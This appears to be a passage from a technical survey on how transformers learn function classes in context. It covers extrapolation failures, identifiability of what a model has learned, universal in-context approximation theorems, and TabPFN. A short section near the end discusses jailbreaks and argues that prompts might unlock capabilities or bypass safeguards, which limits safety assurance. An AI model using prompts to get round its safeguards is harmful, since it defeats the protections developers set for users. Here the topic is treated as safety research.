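The second definition is very demanding if taken literally, because polynomials are unbounded and $\epsilon$ is the same for all of them. Even least squares on an ordinary computer would fail for some prompts, such as those whose inputs are so close together that rounding errors obscure the differences, so it isn't surprising that a trained network doesn't meet the definition. It is more informative that these transformers' error starts to grow just beyond the range of the pretraining coefficients.

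### Do normalisation and attention explain the failure?

Naim and colleagues propose two explanations based on the transformer's architecture. One concerns the final normalisation, which most transformers apply just before computing the output. In an earlier study of linear functions, *Re-examining learning linear functions in context* (2024), Naim, Fouilhé and Asher noticed that predictions level off at fixed limits, which they called boundary values. They conjectured that the model had memorised the largest and smallest values from its training data.

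The later study derives a limit from the architecture. Layer normalisation turns a vector $z$ with $m$ entries into

$$\tilde{z} = \frac{z - \mu}{\sqrt{s^2 + \varepsilon}},$$

where $\mu$ and $s^2$ are the mean and variance of the entries and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny positive constant. The squared length of $\tilde{z}$ is $m s^2/(s^2 + \varepsilon)$, which is never more than $m$. The learned scaling and shift that follow are the same for every prompt, so the result stays within a fixed distance of 0, and so does any prediction that the network computes from it. A transformer with final normalisation therefore has some maximum output $B$, and it can't follow a straight line beyond that value. Normalisation inside the network has no such effect, because residual connections carry unnormalised values around it.

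The theorem guarantees that a limit exists but doesn't give its size, so it can't explain why errors rise as soon as the coefficients leave the pretraining range. To test whether the limit was the main problem, Naim and colleagues trained a transformer without the final normalisation. This model was just as accurate on familiar prompts and failed in the same way on unfamiliar ones. When they multiplied all the outputs in a prompt by a constant, its predictions grew by a much smaller factor, so the model was not computing the correct answer internally and then cutting it off.

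Their other explanation concerns attention. Softmax turns the scores $z_j$ of the $n$ positions into weights $a_j$ proportional to $e^{z_j}$. If the highest score exceeds all the others by at least $\Delta$, its weight is at least

$$\frac{1}{1 + (n-1)\,e^{-\Delta}}.$$

With 40 positions, this weight is 0.16 for a gap of 2 and 0.99 for a gap of 8, so a large gap leaves almost no weight for the rest of the prompt. Naim and colleagues measure this concentration with the effective context size, $1/\sum_j a_j^2$, which is 40 when 40 positions have equal weight and 1 when a single position has all the weight. As they drew queries from wider ranges, the average effective context size in the first layer fell, reaching 1.8 when the range was nine times the original.

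A layer that draws on fewer than two positions can't combine many demonstrations. However, this measurement used unfamiliar queries with familiar demonstrations, while the failure in the table above came from larger coefficients with familiar queries. It doesn't establish that attention also becomes concentrated when the coefficients are larger.

Attention can also fail by spreading too evenly. In *Theory on Attention Dynamics for Out-of-Distribution In-Context Learning*, Deng, Lin and colleagues (2026) analyse a single softmax layer whose inputs come from a fixed set of perpendicular vectors. To predict well, the layer must give most weight to demonstrations with the same input as the query. If the test inputs are perpendicular to all the training inputs, every attention score is 0, so all demonstrations get equal weight and the layer does no better than random guessing.

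Naim and colleagues trained several modified networks to see whether changing either component would prevent the failure. The table shows squared errors for linear functions, with the bottom row calculated from the test distributions.

| Model | Coefficients up to 1 | Up to 3 | Up to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 0.000009 | 0.62 | 27.06 |
| No final normalisation | 0.000004 | 0.63 | 35.98 |
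| Softmax with flatter attention | 0.000007 | 0.83 | 30.41 |
| Linear attention instead of softmax | 0.000009 | 0.53 | 29.71 |
| Neither attention nor normalisation | 0.00007 | 2.27 | 41.92 |
| Transformer features with built-in ridge regression | 0.0007 | 0.007 | 0.08 |
| Always answering 0 | 0.44 | 4.0 | 44.4 |

The fifth model processes each demonstration separately with a small neural network, averages the results, and feeds the average and the query into a second network. It contains neither of the mechanisms proposed as causes but fails even more severely than the transformer, so the failure can occur without them. Both mechanisms are still real, and final normalisation sets a hard limit on the output.

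A more general explanation is that the pretraining prompts never have coefficients larger than 1. The pretraining loss doesn't depend on how the model responds to prompts with larger coefficients, so a flexible network can reach a low loss with any of many procedures that agree on familiar prompts and differ on others. Least squares is one of these procedures, but there is no particular reason to expect training to find it.

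The model with built-in ridge regression is consistent with this explanation. Its transformer part receives only the inputs and turns them into features, and ridge regression then fits the outputs to these features. Since ridge regression is linear in the outputs, scaling the coefficients can't reduce its relative accuracy. The model's squared error rises about a hundredfold in the table, in line with the larger outputs. But its error on familiar prompts is about 80 times that of the standard transformer.

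### Why did one study find tolerance and the other collapse?

Garg and colleagues tripled the task weights and found an error of 0.0278, which is under 3% of the error from always answering 0. Naim and colleagues tripled the range of the coefficients and found a relative error of 15%. The two studies used nearly the same architecture and training procedure.

The studies differ most obviously in the largest factor they tested. Garg and colleagues stopped at a factor of 3, where the error was already 17 times higher than at a factor of 2, and it may well keep rising beyond that. Naim and colleagues went up to a factor of 10, and most of their dramatic numbers come from near the top of that range.

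The pretraining distributions differ too. With coefficients and inputs between −1 and 1, a linear function's output cannot exceed 2 in size. When the range of the coefficients triples, more than a third of the outputs are larger than any that occurred in pretraining. Garg and colleagues used Gaussian distributions, which have no such limit. A typical output in their setup has a size of about 4.5, but much larger ones occasionally occur among the 1.3 billion outputs used in pretraining. A rough calculation suggests that when the weights are tripled, about 95% of the outputs are of sizes that occurred in pretraining. The model still generalised outside its task distribution, since the tripled weight vectors were longer than any in pretraining.

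The 2024 study by Naim and colleagues supports this explanation. They also trained transformers on functions $ax + b$, but with Gaussian coefficients and inputs. When the coefficients were three times as large as in training, a 12-layer transformer had a squared error of 0.3, about 2% of the error from always answering 0. This is close to Garg and colleagues' result. At ten times the scale, the error rose to 37% of that baseline, so Gaussian pretraining made the failure appear at a larger scale but did not prevent it.

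Differences in measurement make the gap between the results look larger. Garg and colleagues report the error after 40 demonstrations, whereas Naim, Bolte and Asher average over all prompt lengths from two demonstrations upwards. Naim, Bolte and Asher also start from a much lower error on familiar prompts, so any increase looks larger as a multiple. Together, these factors make the results look like two parts of the same curve, but this comparison can't isolate any of them because the studies also differ in the number of dimensions.

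### Larger models and broader training

The models might fail because they are small. Garg and colleagues found that larger transformers were usually more accurate on unfamiliar prompts, sometimes much more, even when they were only slightly more accurate on familiar ones. In the 2024 study by Naim and colleagues, when the coefficients were three times larger, a transformer with one layer and one attention head had an error of 5.1, while one with 18 layers had an error of 0.2.

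At ten times the scale, the 18-layer model's error was 64.6, while the very crude method of averaging the outputs of the three nearest demonstrations gave an error of 4.0. Averaging is less accurate than a large transformer on familiar prompts, but it is linear in the outputs, so it keeps its relative accuracy when the scale changes. These models are tiny by current standards, and the results don't show how much further the trend with size would continue.

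Broader pretraining helps more. When Naim, Bolte and Asher drew both inputs and coefficients from the range −10 to 10, the squared error on coefficients of up to 10 fell from 27.06 to 0.49, about 1% of the error from always answering 0. But the error on coefficients of up to 1 rose from 0.000009 to 0.13, almost 30% of the error from always answering 0. Pretraining on a range of −100 to 100 failed, with errors above 2,000 even on small coefficients.

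Squared error probably explains much of this trade-off. The largest functions dominate the loss, so being accurate on small ones reduces it very little. Panwar and colleagues solved the same problem in their mixtures by rescaling the outputs. Naim and colleagues similarly divided the outputs in each prompt by their overall size, then multiplied the prediction by that size. This improved accuracy on very large coefficients, but the error on familiar prompts rose to 0.10.

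Varying the input distribution during pretraining has a similar benefit, though the benefit depends on the architecture. *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* tested prompts whose inputs differed in spread from one prompt to the next. A single linear-attention layer can't adapt to these differences because it applies the same fixed matrix $\Gamma$ to every prompt. In one example, its predictions were on average a third of the correct size, even though pretraining had used the same variety of spreads. Transformers based on GPT-2 did better, particularly after pretraining on varied spreads, but they still did worse than least squares when the inputs were scaled to three times their pretraining size (nine times the variance).

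### Does a procedure tuned to one distribution count as an algorithm?

The remaining reply is that an algorithm doesn't have to work everywhere. The trained linear-attention layer is a good example because we know exactly how it computes predictions from the demonstrations. With long enough prompts, it approaches the best linear predictor for any weight vector, and even for noisy or nonlinear outputs. It is a learning algorithm in the ordinary sense, even though doubling the inputs makes its predictions four times too large. Ridge regression with a fixed penalty is also tuned to a particular noise level, and people still consider it an algorithm.

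Failure outside the pretraining distribution does not show that a model has merely memorised its training data. Garg and colleagues' transformer coped with new weight vectors, unfamiliar orthants and low-dimensional subspaces, so it must have had some general procedure for combining demonstrations.

This reply is not a defence of the more specific claim that the procedure is gradient descent or least squares. Those algorithms specify behaviour on every prompt, including the exact response to larger outputs that Liu and colleagues and Naim and colleagues did not find. It would be accurate to call the transformer's procedure an approximation to least squares over a limited range, but that description would not predict what the model does outside the range. Making such predictions was the main reason for wanting to identify the algorithm.

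## Can we tell which function class a model has learned?

Researchers who run these experiments know which function class they used in pretraining, and they usually report that the model has learned that class. The framework offers no way to identify the class from the trained model alone. Researchers can use Garg and colleagues' definition only to test whether a model has learned a class they have already proposed, under distributions they have already chosen. This limitation matters little when the test prompts resemble the pretraining prompts, but it matters to anyone who wants to know what the model will do with other prompts.

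### Three meanings of "the learned class"

Part of the difficulty is that the phrase can refer to three different things:

- The predicted set contains the functions that the model predicts to within a chosen error, given enough demonstrations.
- The traced set contains the functions that the model's outputs can follow. With fixed demonstrations and a varying query, the outputs trace out one function, and other demonstrations give other functions.
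- The implied distribution is the task distribution for which the model's predictions would be Bayes-optimal.

The implied distribution has the firmest theoretical basis. Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) explain in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* that a sufficiently expressive network that fully minimises its pretraining loss becomes the Bayesian predictor for its pretraining distribution. They add that real models may fall short because of limited data, limited capacity or imperfect optimisation.

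The recall predictor for the two tasks $w = 1$ and $w = -1$ shows how much the three can differ. Its implied distribution puts half the probability on each task. Its predicted set, given many noisy demonstrations, contains only lines with slopes close to 1 or −1. Its traced set is much larger, because demonstrations can produce any slope between −1 and 1. For example, the single demonstration $1 \to 0.1$ produces the slope $\tanh(0.4) = 0.38$. The predictor can therefore output the line $0.38x$, but it can't learn this line from samples of it, because more samples push its estimate towards 1.

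### Why a low loss cannot single out a class

Different function classes can agree on every pretraining prompt. When they do, we can't tell from a low pretraining loss which class a model has learned, because the loss depends only on the model's predictions for those prompts, and these would be the same for either class.

For example, suppose that pretraining uses the functions $f(x) = wx$, with both $w$ and $x$ between −1 and 1. A second class contains the same functions with their outputs clipped, so that any value above 1 becomes 1 and any value below −1 becomes −1. The pretraining data fit both classes equally well, because $wx$ always stays between −1 and 1. If a prompt then gives the demonstration $0.2 \to 0.6$, which implies $w = 3$, and the query $x = 1$, a model that has learned the linear functions answers 3, and one that has learned the clipped functions answers 1.

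We can test a trained model on this prompt. An output of 3 would rule out clipping at 1 but not clipping at 4. No finite number of tests can rule out every rival class.

Pretraining on a distribution with no upper limit, such as a Gaussian, may not solve the problem. Every range of outputs then has some probability, so clipping at any level raises the loss, but the increase can be far too small to detect. If $w$ and $x$ are both standard Gaussian numbers, a model that predicts perfectly except for clipping its answers at 10 has a mean squared error of about 0.00002, compared with 1 for always answering 0. The original transformer's normalised error after 40 demonstrations was 30 times larger than this clipping error, so we could not have detected such clipping from its loss.

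Admittedly, this is just the problem of induction, which affects every claim that goes beyond the available data. Scientists use further evidence or background assumptions to choose between theories that fit the same observations, and the claim here is only that the loss doesn't supply these. The danger has also appeared in experiments by Naim and colleagues, where networks that matched least squares on familiar prompts departed from it as soon as the coefficients left the pretraining range.

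### Why "class" is too coarse a description

Even if we knew the right class, we could not infer the model's predictions from it. Consider linear functions of three variables. In the dense version, all three weights are drawn from a standard Gaussian. In the sparse version, one randomly chosen weight is Gaussian and the other two are 0. Every sparse function is a limit of dense ones, since two of the Gaussian weights can be arbitrarily close to 0.

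Suppose the prompt contains the noiseless demonstrations $(1,1,0) \to 1$ and $(1,0,1) \to 1$. The sparsest linear function that fits both has weights $(1,0,0)$. The best estimate for dense functions is the minimum-norm fit, $(2/3, 1/3, 1/3)$. For the query $(0,1,1)$, the sparse predictor answers 0 and the dense predictor answers 0.67. Both predictors fit a linear function, but only the sparse one recovers $f(x) = x_1$ from these demonstrations.

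Yadlowsky and colleagues' experiments on mixtures showed that transformers pretrained on dense and sparse functions also differ in this way. So what a model learns is more like a distribution over functions than a set of functions. This distribution can differ from the pretraining one, since models trained on a long finite list of tasks can behave as if the tasks came from a Gaussian.

Predictions don't always determine a distribution either. The same ridge regression predictor is Bayes-optimal for Gaussian weights of variance 1 with noise of variance 0.25 and for Gaussian weights of variance 4 with noise of variance 1, because its predictions depend only on the ratio of the two variances. We could tell these cases apart if the model also output its uncertainty.

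Short prompts cause a separate ambiguity, even when a model gives full probabilities. Genewein and colleagues pretrain networks on sequences of coin flips, where each sequence comes from a coin whose probability of heads is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. A distribution of just two equally common coins, with probabilities of heads of 0.211 and 0.789, has the same mean, variance and third moment, so both distributions assign the same probability to every sequence of up to three flips. After two heads, the probability of another is 0.75 under both. They first differ on the fourth flip, where the probability of another head after three heads is 0.80 under the uniform distribution and 0.78 under the two-coin distribution. If a model were trained only on sequences of three flips, its loss could not distinguish the two distributions. Genewein and colleagues use sequences of 100 flips, which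 constrain the distribution far more.

### From ReLU networks to linear functions

One of the original experiments seems to show a model learning a function class it was not trained on. Garg and colleagues gave demonstrations of linear functions to the transformer they had pretrained on random two-layer ReLU networks. The table shows the transformer's normalised errors and those of a ReLU network trained from scratch on the same demonstrations.

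| Demonstrations of a linear function | Transformer pretrained on ReLU networks | ReLU network trained on the demonstrations | Least squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0 |
| 50 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.003 | 0 |

The transformer learns linear functions, but much more slowly than least squares. Its errors are closer to those of a learner that fits a ReLU network to data from a linear function.

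Whether linear functions count as a new class for this model depends on whether we describe its pretraining as a set of functions or as a distribution over them. The set of ReLU networks includes every linear function, because two of the 100 hidden units are enough to reproduce $w^\top x$, by the same identity that Bai and colleagues used to represent negative errors. But a random ReLU network is almost never linear, so the model transfers to functions inside the pretraining class but outside the pretraining distribution.

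The result is less surprising given that every ReLU network in this experiment is the sum of a linear function and a function that gives the same value for $x$ and $-x$. This follows from the identity $\max(0,t) = t/2 + |t|/2$. With the random weights that Garg and colleagues used, the linear part accounts for half of the average squared output. The function behind every pretraining prompt therefore had a substantial linear part, and a model that couldn't estimate that part would have had a high loss.

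In *In-Context Learning on Function Classes Unveiled for Transformers*, Wang, Jiang and Li (2024) construct transformers that approximately carry out gradient descent on the parameters of a neural network. They show that such a transformer can learn linear functions in context by training the network to approximate them. They do not show that Garg and colleagues' transformer learns this way.

The predicted set can also exclude typical members of the class that the model was trained on. After 100 demonstrations in this experiment, the transformer's error is 0.01 on linear functions and 0.17 on new ReLU networks from its pretraining distribution. If we require an error of at most 0.05, the predicted set contains typical linear functions but not typical ReLU networks from that distribution. The error is lower on linear functions because they have fewer unknown numbers to infer. Mao and colleagues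 list it as an open question why models only learn functions from their pretraining class. This example suggests that the truth of that premise depends on whether "class" means a set, a distribution or a level of accuracy.

### Could simplicity settle the matter?

Perhaps training favours the simplest class that fits. The linear functions have a shorter description than the clipped ones, so we might infer that the model has learned them. Some evidence supports such a bias. Mao and colleagues interpret several studies of mixtures as evidence that transformers choose the best-fitting class with the shortest description, and Wurgaft and colleagues needed a complexity penalty to predict which strategy a transformer would follow.

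In both cases, however, the researchers supplied the candidates. In the studies of mixtures, the model chose among classes that were all present in pretraining, and Wurgaft and colleagues compared two predictors they had specified in advance. Neither result provides a way to search through every class that fits the pretraining prompts.

How simple a function is also depends on the model computing it. A straight line is simple to write down, but a transformer with a final normalisation layer has a maximum output, so it can't follow one indefinitely. The apparent preference for low frequencies that Panwar and colleagues observed came from the pretraining mixture.

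### Could we look inside the network?

Another approach is to examine the model's internal computation. If we found a component that computes $wx$ and could show that nothing later in the network clips its output, we could distinguish the two classes in the example.

Shen and colleagues found a correlation between attention scores and an estimator's weights, which is evidence that training had picked out the relevant directions. But they derived the estimator from a function class they already knew, so the method tests a proposed class instead of discovering one. They also measured the correlation on prompts from the pretraining distribution, so it doesn't show how the attention scores behave on prompts from other distributions.

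Anwar, Saparov and colleagues (2024), in *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, judged that interpretability techniques were not scalable or general enough to explain in-context learning in a language model as a whole. They were more hopeful about case studies that restrict the task and the form of the prompt. In one such study, Halawi and colleagues gave language models demonstrations with incorrect labels and found attention heads in late layers that copy the false information. Results like this explain particular behaviours, but they don't provide a list of the functions a model can learn. Findings about one network may not even apply to another with the same training, since Hagiwara's ten networks reached similar accuracy through different internal computations.

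### Could the predictions reveal a prior?

Cognitive scientists face a similar problem with people. They can't directly observe a person's expectations about functions, so they ask which prior distribution would make the person's guesses most likely. *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models* (Akata, Voudouris and colleagues, AISTATS 2026) applies this method to language models.

Their priors are Gaussian processes, which are probability distributions over functions. A formula called the kernel gives the correlation between a function's values at two inputs a distance $\delta$ apart. With a length scale of 1, the Matérn ½ kernel gives a correlation of $e^{-\delta}$ and the squared exponential kernel gives $e^{-\delta^2/2}$. At a distance of 0.1, the correlations are 0.905 and 0.995. Functions from the Matérn ½ kernel are therefore jagged at every scale, while those from the squared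 exponential kernel are very smooth. Larger length scales make the functions vary more slowly.

Akata and colleagues drew 200 functions from each of four such priors, which combined each kernel with length scales of 1 and 8. The functions took inputs with one to four dimensions. They gave the model up to 49 noisy demonstrations as text, with inputs between 0 and 29, and asked it for the output at a new input. The main experiments used versions of Qwen-3 with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters.

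They compared the models' average absolute errors with two references. Gaussian process regression with the matching kernel served as an approximate lower bound. The upper bound was the expected error of copying the output of the nearest demonstration, which at a distance $d$ is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2V(d)}{\pi}}, \qquad V(d) = 2\sigma_f^2 + 2\sigma_\epsilon^2 - 2k(d),$$

where $k$ is the kernel, $\sigma_f^2$ is the variance of the function and $\sigma_\epsilon^2$ is the variance of the noise. Qwen's errors were well below the upper bound and approached the lower one as demonstrations accumulated. The two larger models did better than the smallest, with no significant difference between them.

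The nearest-neighbour upper bound is easy to beat. With the variances that the study reports, 0.001 for both the function and the noise, copying the nearest output has an expected error of at least 0.036, which is the expected error of always answering 0. Closeness to Gaussian process regression is therefore more informative. Gaussian process regression isn't a strict lower bound, though, since Qwen's errors fell below it after a few demonstrations of functions with short length scales. Not all the language models did as well as Qwen. Among the Llama models, only the one with 70 billion parameters ever beat the nearest-neighbour bound, and it did so only occasionally. The two Mistral models performed very poorly.

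To estimate a language model's prior, Akata and colleagues computed each candidate kernel's prediction from the same demonstrations, as a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and variance $v$, and scored the model's answer by its log-likelihood under that Gaussian. For one-dimensional functions, the answers were most likely under the jagged Matérn ½ kernel and least likely under the squared exponential, even when the true functions were smooth. In three and four dimensions, the order reversed. They conclude that language models' priors favour rough functions in low dimensions, whereas people seem to expect smooth ones.

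The researchers point out a serious problem with this inference. A rough kernel leaves more uncertainty between demonstrations, so its Gaussian is wider and penalises large errors less. Suppose a smooth kernel and a rough one predict the same mean, with variances of 0.001 and 0.1. An answer that misses the mean by 0.03 has a log-likelihood of 2.1 under the smooth kernel and 0.2 under the rough one. For an answer that misses by 0.3, the values are −42 and −0.2. A model biased towards smooth functions that makes occasional large errors would therefore look like a model biased towards rough ones.

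Akata and colleagues tested the method on predictors whose kernel they knew, by replacing the language model with Gaussian process regression. The method did not reliably recover the kernel. Predictions made with the squared exponential kernel, on functions drawn from that kernel, had a much higher likelihood under Matérn ½ than under the squared exponential. The researchers then tried a correction that adds the same extra variance, estimated from the data, to every candidate kernel. This made the language models' answers more likely under the smoother kernels, though the effect partly depended on the functions in the prompt. The main finding about roughness is therefore not secure, although a preference for short length scales remained after the correction.

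Akata and colleagues also tested whether further training changes the apparent prior. They trained small add-on matrices for each layer on smooth one-dimensional functions drawn from the squared exponential kernel with length scale 8. Supervised fine-tuning trained the model to reproduce the correct answers, while reinforcement learning rewarded it for answers close to them. The table shows the average log-likelihood of the 8-billion-parameter model's answers under that kernel after 2,000 training steps.

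| Functions in the prompt | Before | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth (squared exponential) | −6,390 | −3,830 | −3,990 |
| Jagged (Matérn ½) | −5,030 | −5,980 | −3,780 |

Both methods made the answers on smooth functions more compatible with a smooth prior, and both lowered the prediction error. On jagged functions, only reinforcement learning did so, which Akata and colleagues take as tentative evidence that it generalises better. But the scores don't show whether a model has learned a new prior or only become more accurate. When Akata and colleagues repeated the training with a Llama model, its answers became more likely under every kernel, probably because they became less noisy.

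Likelihood methods also assume that the model has a prior. A Bayesian predictor for data whose order doesn't matter must satisfy the martingale condition, which means that adding an observation sampled from its own predictions to the prompt leaves its next prediction unchanged on average. Falck and colleagues (2024), cited by Akata and colleagues, found that language models violate this condition. For such a model, the best-scoring kernel is only the closest of the candidates, and the implied prior may not exist.

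### What could any prompt make a model compute?

So far, the prompts have contained genuine demonstrations of some function. A separate question is what the traced set would include if any prompt were allowed, that is, what a fixed model could compute given any prompt.

Petrov's (2025) doctoral thesis, *Universal In-context Approximation*, defines an architecture as a universal in-context approximator for a class of functions if its weights can be fixed so that, for every function in the class and every error $\epsilon > 0$, some prompt makes the model approximate the function to within $\epsilon$. Ordinary universal approximation theorems let the weights depend on the function, but here only the prompt changes.

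According to the thesis, the first work on this question, from 2023, needed a model that stored all the possible functions up to a given precision. Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024), in *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator*, showed that a single attention head can approximate any continuous function, given a suitable prefix of vectors. Their proof applies to inputs on a sphere, where the attention score between two vectors measures their distance, so the head can give most weight to the parts of the prefix nearest the query. The thesis extends the result to recurrent networks, where the prompt length grows as $\epsilon^{-d}$ for error $\epsilon$ and $d$ input variables. With ten variables, halving the error requires a prompt about a thousand times longer.

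Related results cover other kinds of function. *Ask, and it shall be given* proves that prompting is Turing-complete, so one transformer of finite size can compute any computable function with the right prompt. *A Theoretical Framework for Prompt Engineering* (2025) shows that much shorter prompts are enough to approximate continuous functions if the transformer's first layer uses a specially designed activation function.

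All these models have carefully chosen weights. Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, removed that requirement. They take a network with a single softmax attention layer, fill it with random numbers and never train it. They then construct a soft prompt, a series of vectors that need not correspond to any tokens, which makes the network imitate the Nadaraya–Watson estimator:

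$$\hat{f}(x) = \frac{\sum_i e^{-\lVert x - x_i\rVert^2/2h^2}\, y_i}{\sum_i e^{-\lVert x - x_i\rVert^2/2h^2}}.$$

This estimator averages known outputs $y_i$, giving more weight to those whose inputs are closer to the query. The number $h$ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance.

The construction works because softmax attention already has almost this form. Expanding the exponent gives

$$-\frac{\lVert x - x_i\rVert^2}{2h^2} = -\frac{\lVert x\rVert^2}{2h^2} + \frac{x_i^\top x}{h^2} - \frac{\lVert x_i\rVert^2}{2h^2}.$$

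The first term on the right is the same for every $i$, so it cancels when softmax divides by the total. The rest is linear in the query, as are attention scores. So for each $i$, we can solve a set of linear equations for a prompt vector that has the right score with every query and contributes the value $y_i$. With random Gaussian weights, these equations have a solution with probability 1. The query also attends to itself, which would distort the average, so Hsu and Lai raise the scores of all the prompt vectors until the query's share is negligible.

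The squared error falls as the number of prompt vectors grows, at roughly the minimax rate for estimating a smooth function from the same number of demonstrations. For functions of smoothness 1 in two dimensions, halving the squared error takes four times as many prompt vectors.

An untrained network's traced set can thus come arbitrarily close to every reasonably smooth function. The network has learned nothing, and all the information about the function is in the prompt, which works as a lookup table. We therefore can't infer what a model has learned from its traced set.

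Genewein and colleagues reach narrower conclusions about trained models. They show that some prompt of ordinary tokens can always adapt a Bayesian predictor to a single task that had positive probability in pretraining, but prompting may not be able to adapt it to a mixture of tasks. In their coin experiments, a soft prompt of six vectors made the pretrained networks optimal for a coin that lands heads 20% of the time, and it worked better than any sequence of six real flips. But no prompt they found made the networks optimal for an equal mixture of coins that land heads 20% and 80% of the time, although changing the weights could. Starting from a uniform prior over the coin's bias, any sequence of flips leads to beliefs with a single peak, while the mixture requires two.

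These results don't contradict the universality theorems, which concern functions of a single query and allow very long prompts. Genewein and colleagues tuned short prefixes and required the model to keep adapting correctly to the flips that followed.

### Why this limits safety assurance

Anwar and colleagues connect universal approximation to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do something its developers trained it to refuse. They argue that if a suitable prompt exists for every behaviour, it might be impossible to prevent jailbreaks entirely. They think the result of Petrov and colleagues indicates that this could hold for models of realistic size.

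The identifiability argument raises a related difficulty for assurance, which means providing evidence that a system is safe. Tests of a model's behaviour cover only the prompts that someone has tried. To extend the results to other prompts, we would need to know what the model can learn from them, and Anwar and colleagues say it is unclear which functions models can and can't learn in context. They warn that a prompt might therefore enable dangerous new capabilities or bypass safeguards.

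There are reasons to be cautious about the theorems. Their proofs used hand-picked weights and required unrealistically long prompts, although a trained model's existing skills might shorten the prompts needed. Hsu and Lai's result weakens the objection about weights but relies on soft prompts. These are arbitrary vectors, which someone running an open-weight model can supply but someone who can only type text can't.

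A lookup table is also a poor model of a dangerous jailbreak. To build Hsu and Lai's prompt, an attacker must already have samples of the function they want, so they learn little from the network. The worrying case is a short prompt that draws on knowledge already in the weights, and the universality theorems don't address how easy such prompts are to find. Petrov notes that we also don't know whether gradient descent produces universal in-context approximators, or whether models trained on internet text are among them.

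## How well does the setup describe language models and other systems in use?

Prior-data fitted networks, which are in practical use, fit the function-learning setup almost exactly. They are transformers pretrained on artificial datasets so that they can predict the missing labels of a real dataset in one forward pass. Language models fit the setup much less well, because they learn from text in which tasks, inputs and outputs are not marked.

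### Networks pretrained on artificial tables

The best-known prior-data fitted network is TabPFN, which Prior Labs develops for tables. Suppose each row of a table lists a patient's measurements, and the last column records whether the patient recovered. The rows with a known outcome are the demonstrations, a row without one is the query, and the task is the unknown relation between the measurements and the outcome. TabPFN takes the whole table as its prompt and keeps its weights fixed, whereas using XGBoost would require training a new model on the table's rows.

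To pretrain such a network, as *On the Uncertainty Quantification Ability of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) explains, the designers choose a prior, which here means a probability distribution over artificial prediction tasks. Training repeatedly draws a dataset from the prior and adjusts the network to predict labels held back from it. Given the labelled rows $D$ and a query $x$, the network outputs a distribution $q(y \mid x, D)$ over possible labels, and its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true label. If $p$ is the Bayes-optimal distribution under the prior, the average loss is

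$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\log q(y \mid x, D)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[-\log p(y \mid x, D)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)\big].$$

The last term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far $q$ is from $p$ and is 0 only when they are equal. The network can't affect the first term on the right, so training pushes $q$ towards $p$. This is the counterpart for whole distributions of the earlier result that a transformer with the lowest possible squared error makes the Bayes-optimal prediction.

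Real tables are not drawn from TabPFN's prior, so the equation guarantees nothing about them. Every practical use of TabPFN relies on generalisation outside the pretraining distribution, and only tests can show how well it generalises.

TabPFN works very well on standard benchmarks. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) describes the latest version, which accepts up to a million rows and 6,000 columns, compared with 1,000 and 100 for the first. On TabArena, a benchmark of 51 datasets, TabPFN-3.5 finished 84 Elo points ahead of TabFM, a similar model from Google, and used a tenth of the time. It finished 130 points ahead of AutoGluon, which tunes and combines many conventional models. On the usual Elo scale, these leads correspond to winning about 62% and 68% of comparisons.

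The results are weaker when the queries differ systematically from the labelled rows. *Beyond IID* (2026) compared three pretrained tabular models, including the older TabPFN-2.6, with eight conventional methods on 142 datasets. Some datasets had grouped splits, where the test rows come from a group that is absent from the labelled rows, such as another hospital. Others had temporal splits, where the test rows come from a later period. The pretrained models did best on small datasets with random splits, but conventional methods won on grouped data and on very large tables. TabPFN-3.5 now ranks first on this benchmark overall, though tuned ensembles of conventional neural networks still lead on its grouped, temporal and large datasets. On grouped and temporal data with up to 100,000 rows, TabPFN-3.5 matches the best conventional methods.

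The older methods can also do better in individual applications. In *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026), XGBoost outscored TabPFN-3 on two intensive-care datasets, by 0.819 to 0.792 on MIMIC and by 0.792 to 0.759 on eICU. TabPFN-3 was ahead on four of the study's other six clinical datasets.

### Why the choice of artificial tasks matters most

A convolutional network for images has assumptions about images built into its architecture. TabPFN's assumptions come mainly from the artificial tasks it is trained on, according to Rezaee (2026) in *The Illusion of Replacement*. The choice of prior, which determines those tasks, therefore settles much of what a statistician would decide when choosing a model.

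For example, suppose a table has one input column and four labelled rows: $1 \to 0$, $2 \to 0$, $3 \to 1$ and $4 \to 1$. The query is 6. If all the artificial tasks were straight lines with some noise, a well-trained network would predict about 1.9, by extending the line of best fit. If they were all steps from 0 to 1 at a random threshold, it would predict 1. Each prediction is optimal for its prior, and more pretraining on either prior would not bring them closer.

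The prior also determines how confident the network is. If the artificial tasks contain less noise than real tables, the network will tend to be overconfident, however well training has minimised its loss.

*Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) lists the priors used for each version of TabPFN. The first version learned from data generated by neural networks with random weights and by structural causal models. A structural causal model is a set of variables in which each depends on some of the others through a function plus noise. The designers draw such a model at random and use some of its variables as input columns and another as the label. Later versions used increasingly varied causal models, and one variant, Real-TabPFN, added pretraining on real tables.

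For version 3.5, Prior Labs changed the prior to target known weaknesses. The artificial tables now include more columns, more categories per column, and groups that appear only among the test rows. Without such groups, the pretraining loss never penalises a network for failing on them. The new version improved on grouped data, but Prior Labs also doubled the width of the network, changed how it encodes each cell and, for some grouped datasets, gave the model the group identifiers. The benchmark results therefore don't show how much of the improvement came from the prior.

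The designers also make real tables look more like artificial ones before the network processes them. In earlier experiments, multiplying the inputs by 3 ruined a transformer's predictions. TabPFN-3.5 rescales every column to a standard range, so a change of units has no such effect. It also gives the network each value's rank within its column, which stays the same if incomes, for example, are replaced by their logarithms. These steps remove some kinds of distribution shift, so the network doesn't have to handle them.

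### What separates language models from the setup

The table lists the main differences between the function-learning setup and language models.

| | Function-learning setup | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data | Input-output pairs | Ordinary text |
| Scored predictions | Outputs only | Every token |
| Source of a sequence | One function for the whole prompt | No fixed function |
| Inputs | Usually independent | Each token depends on earlier ones |
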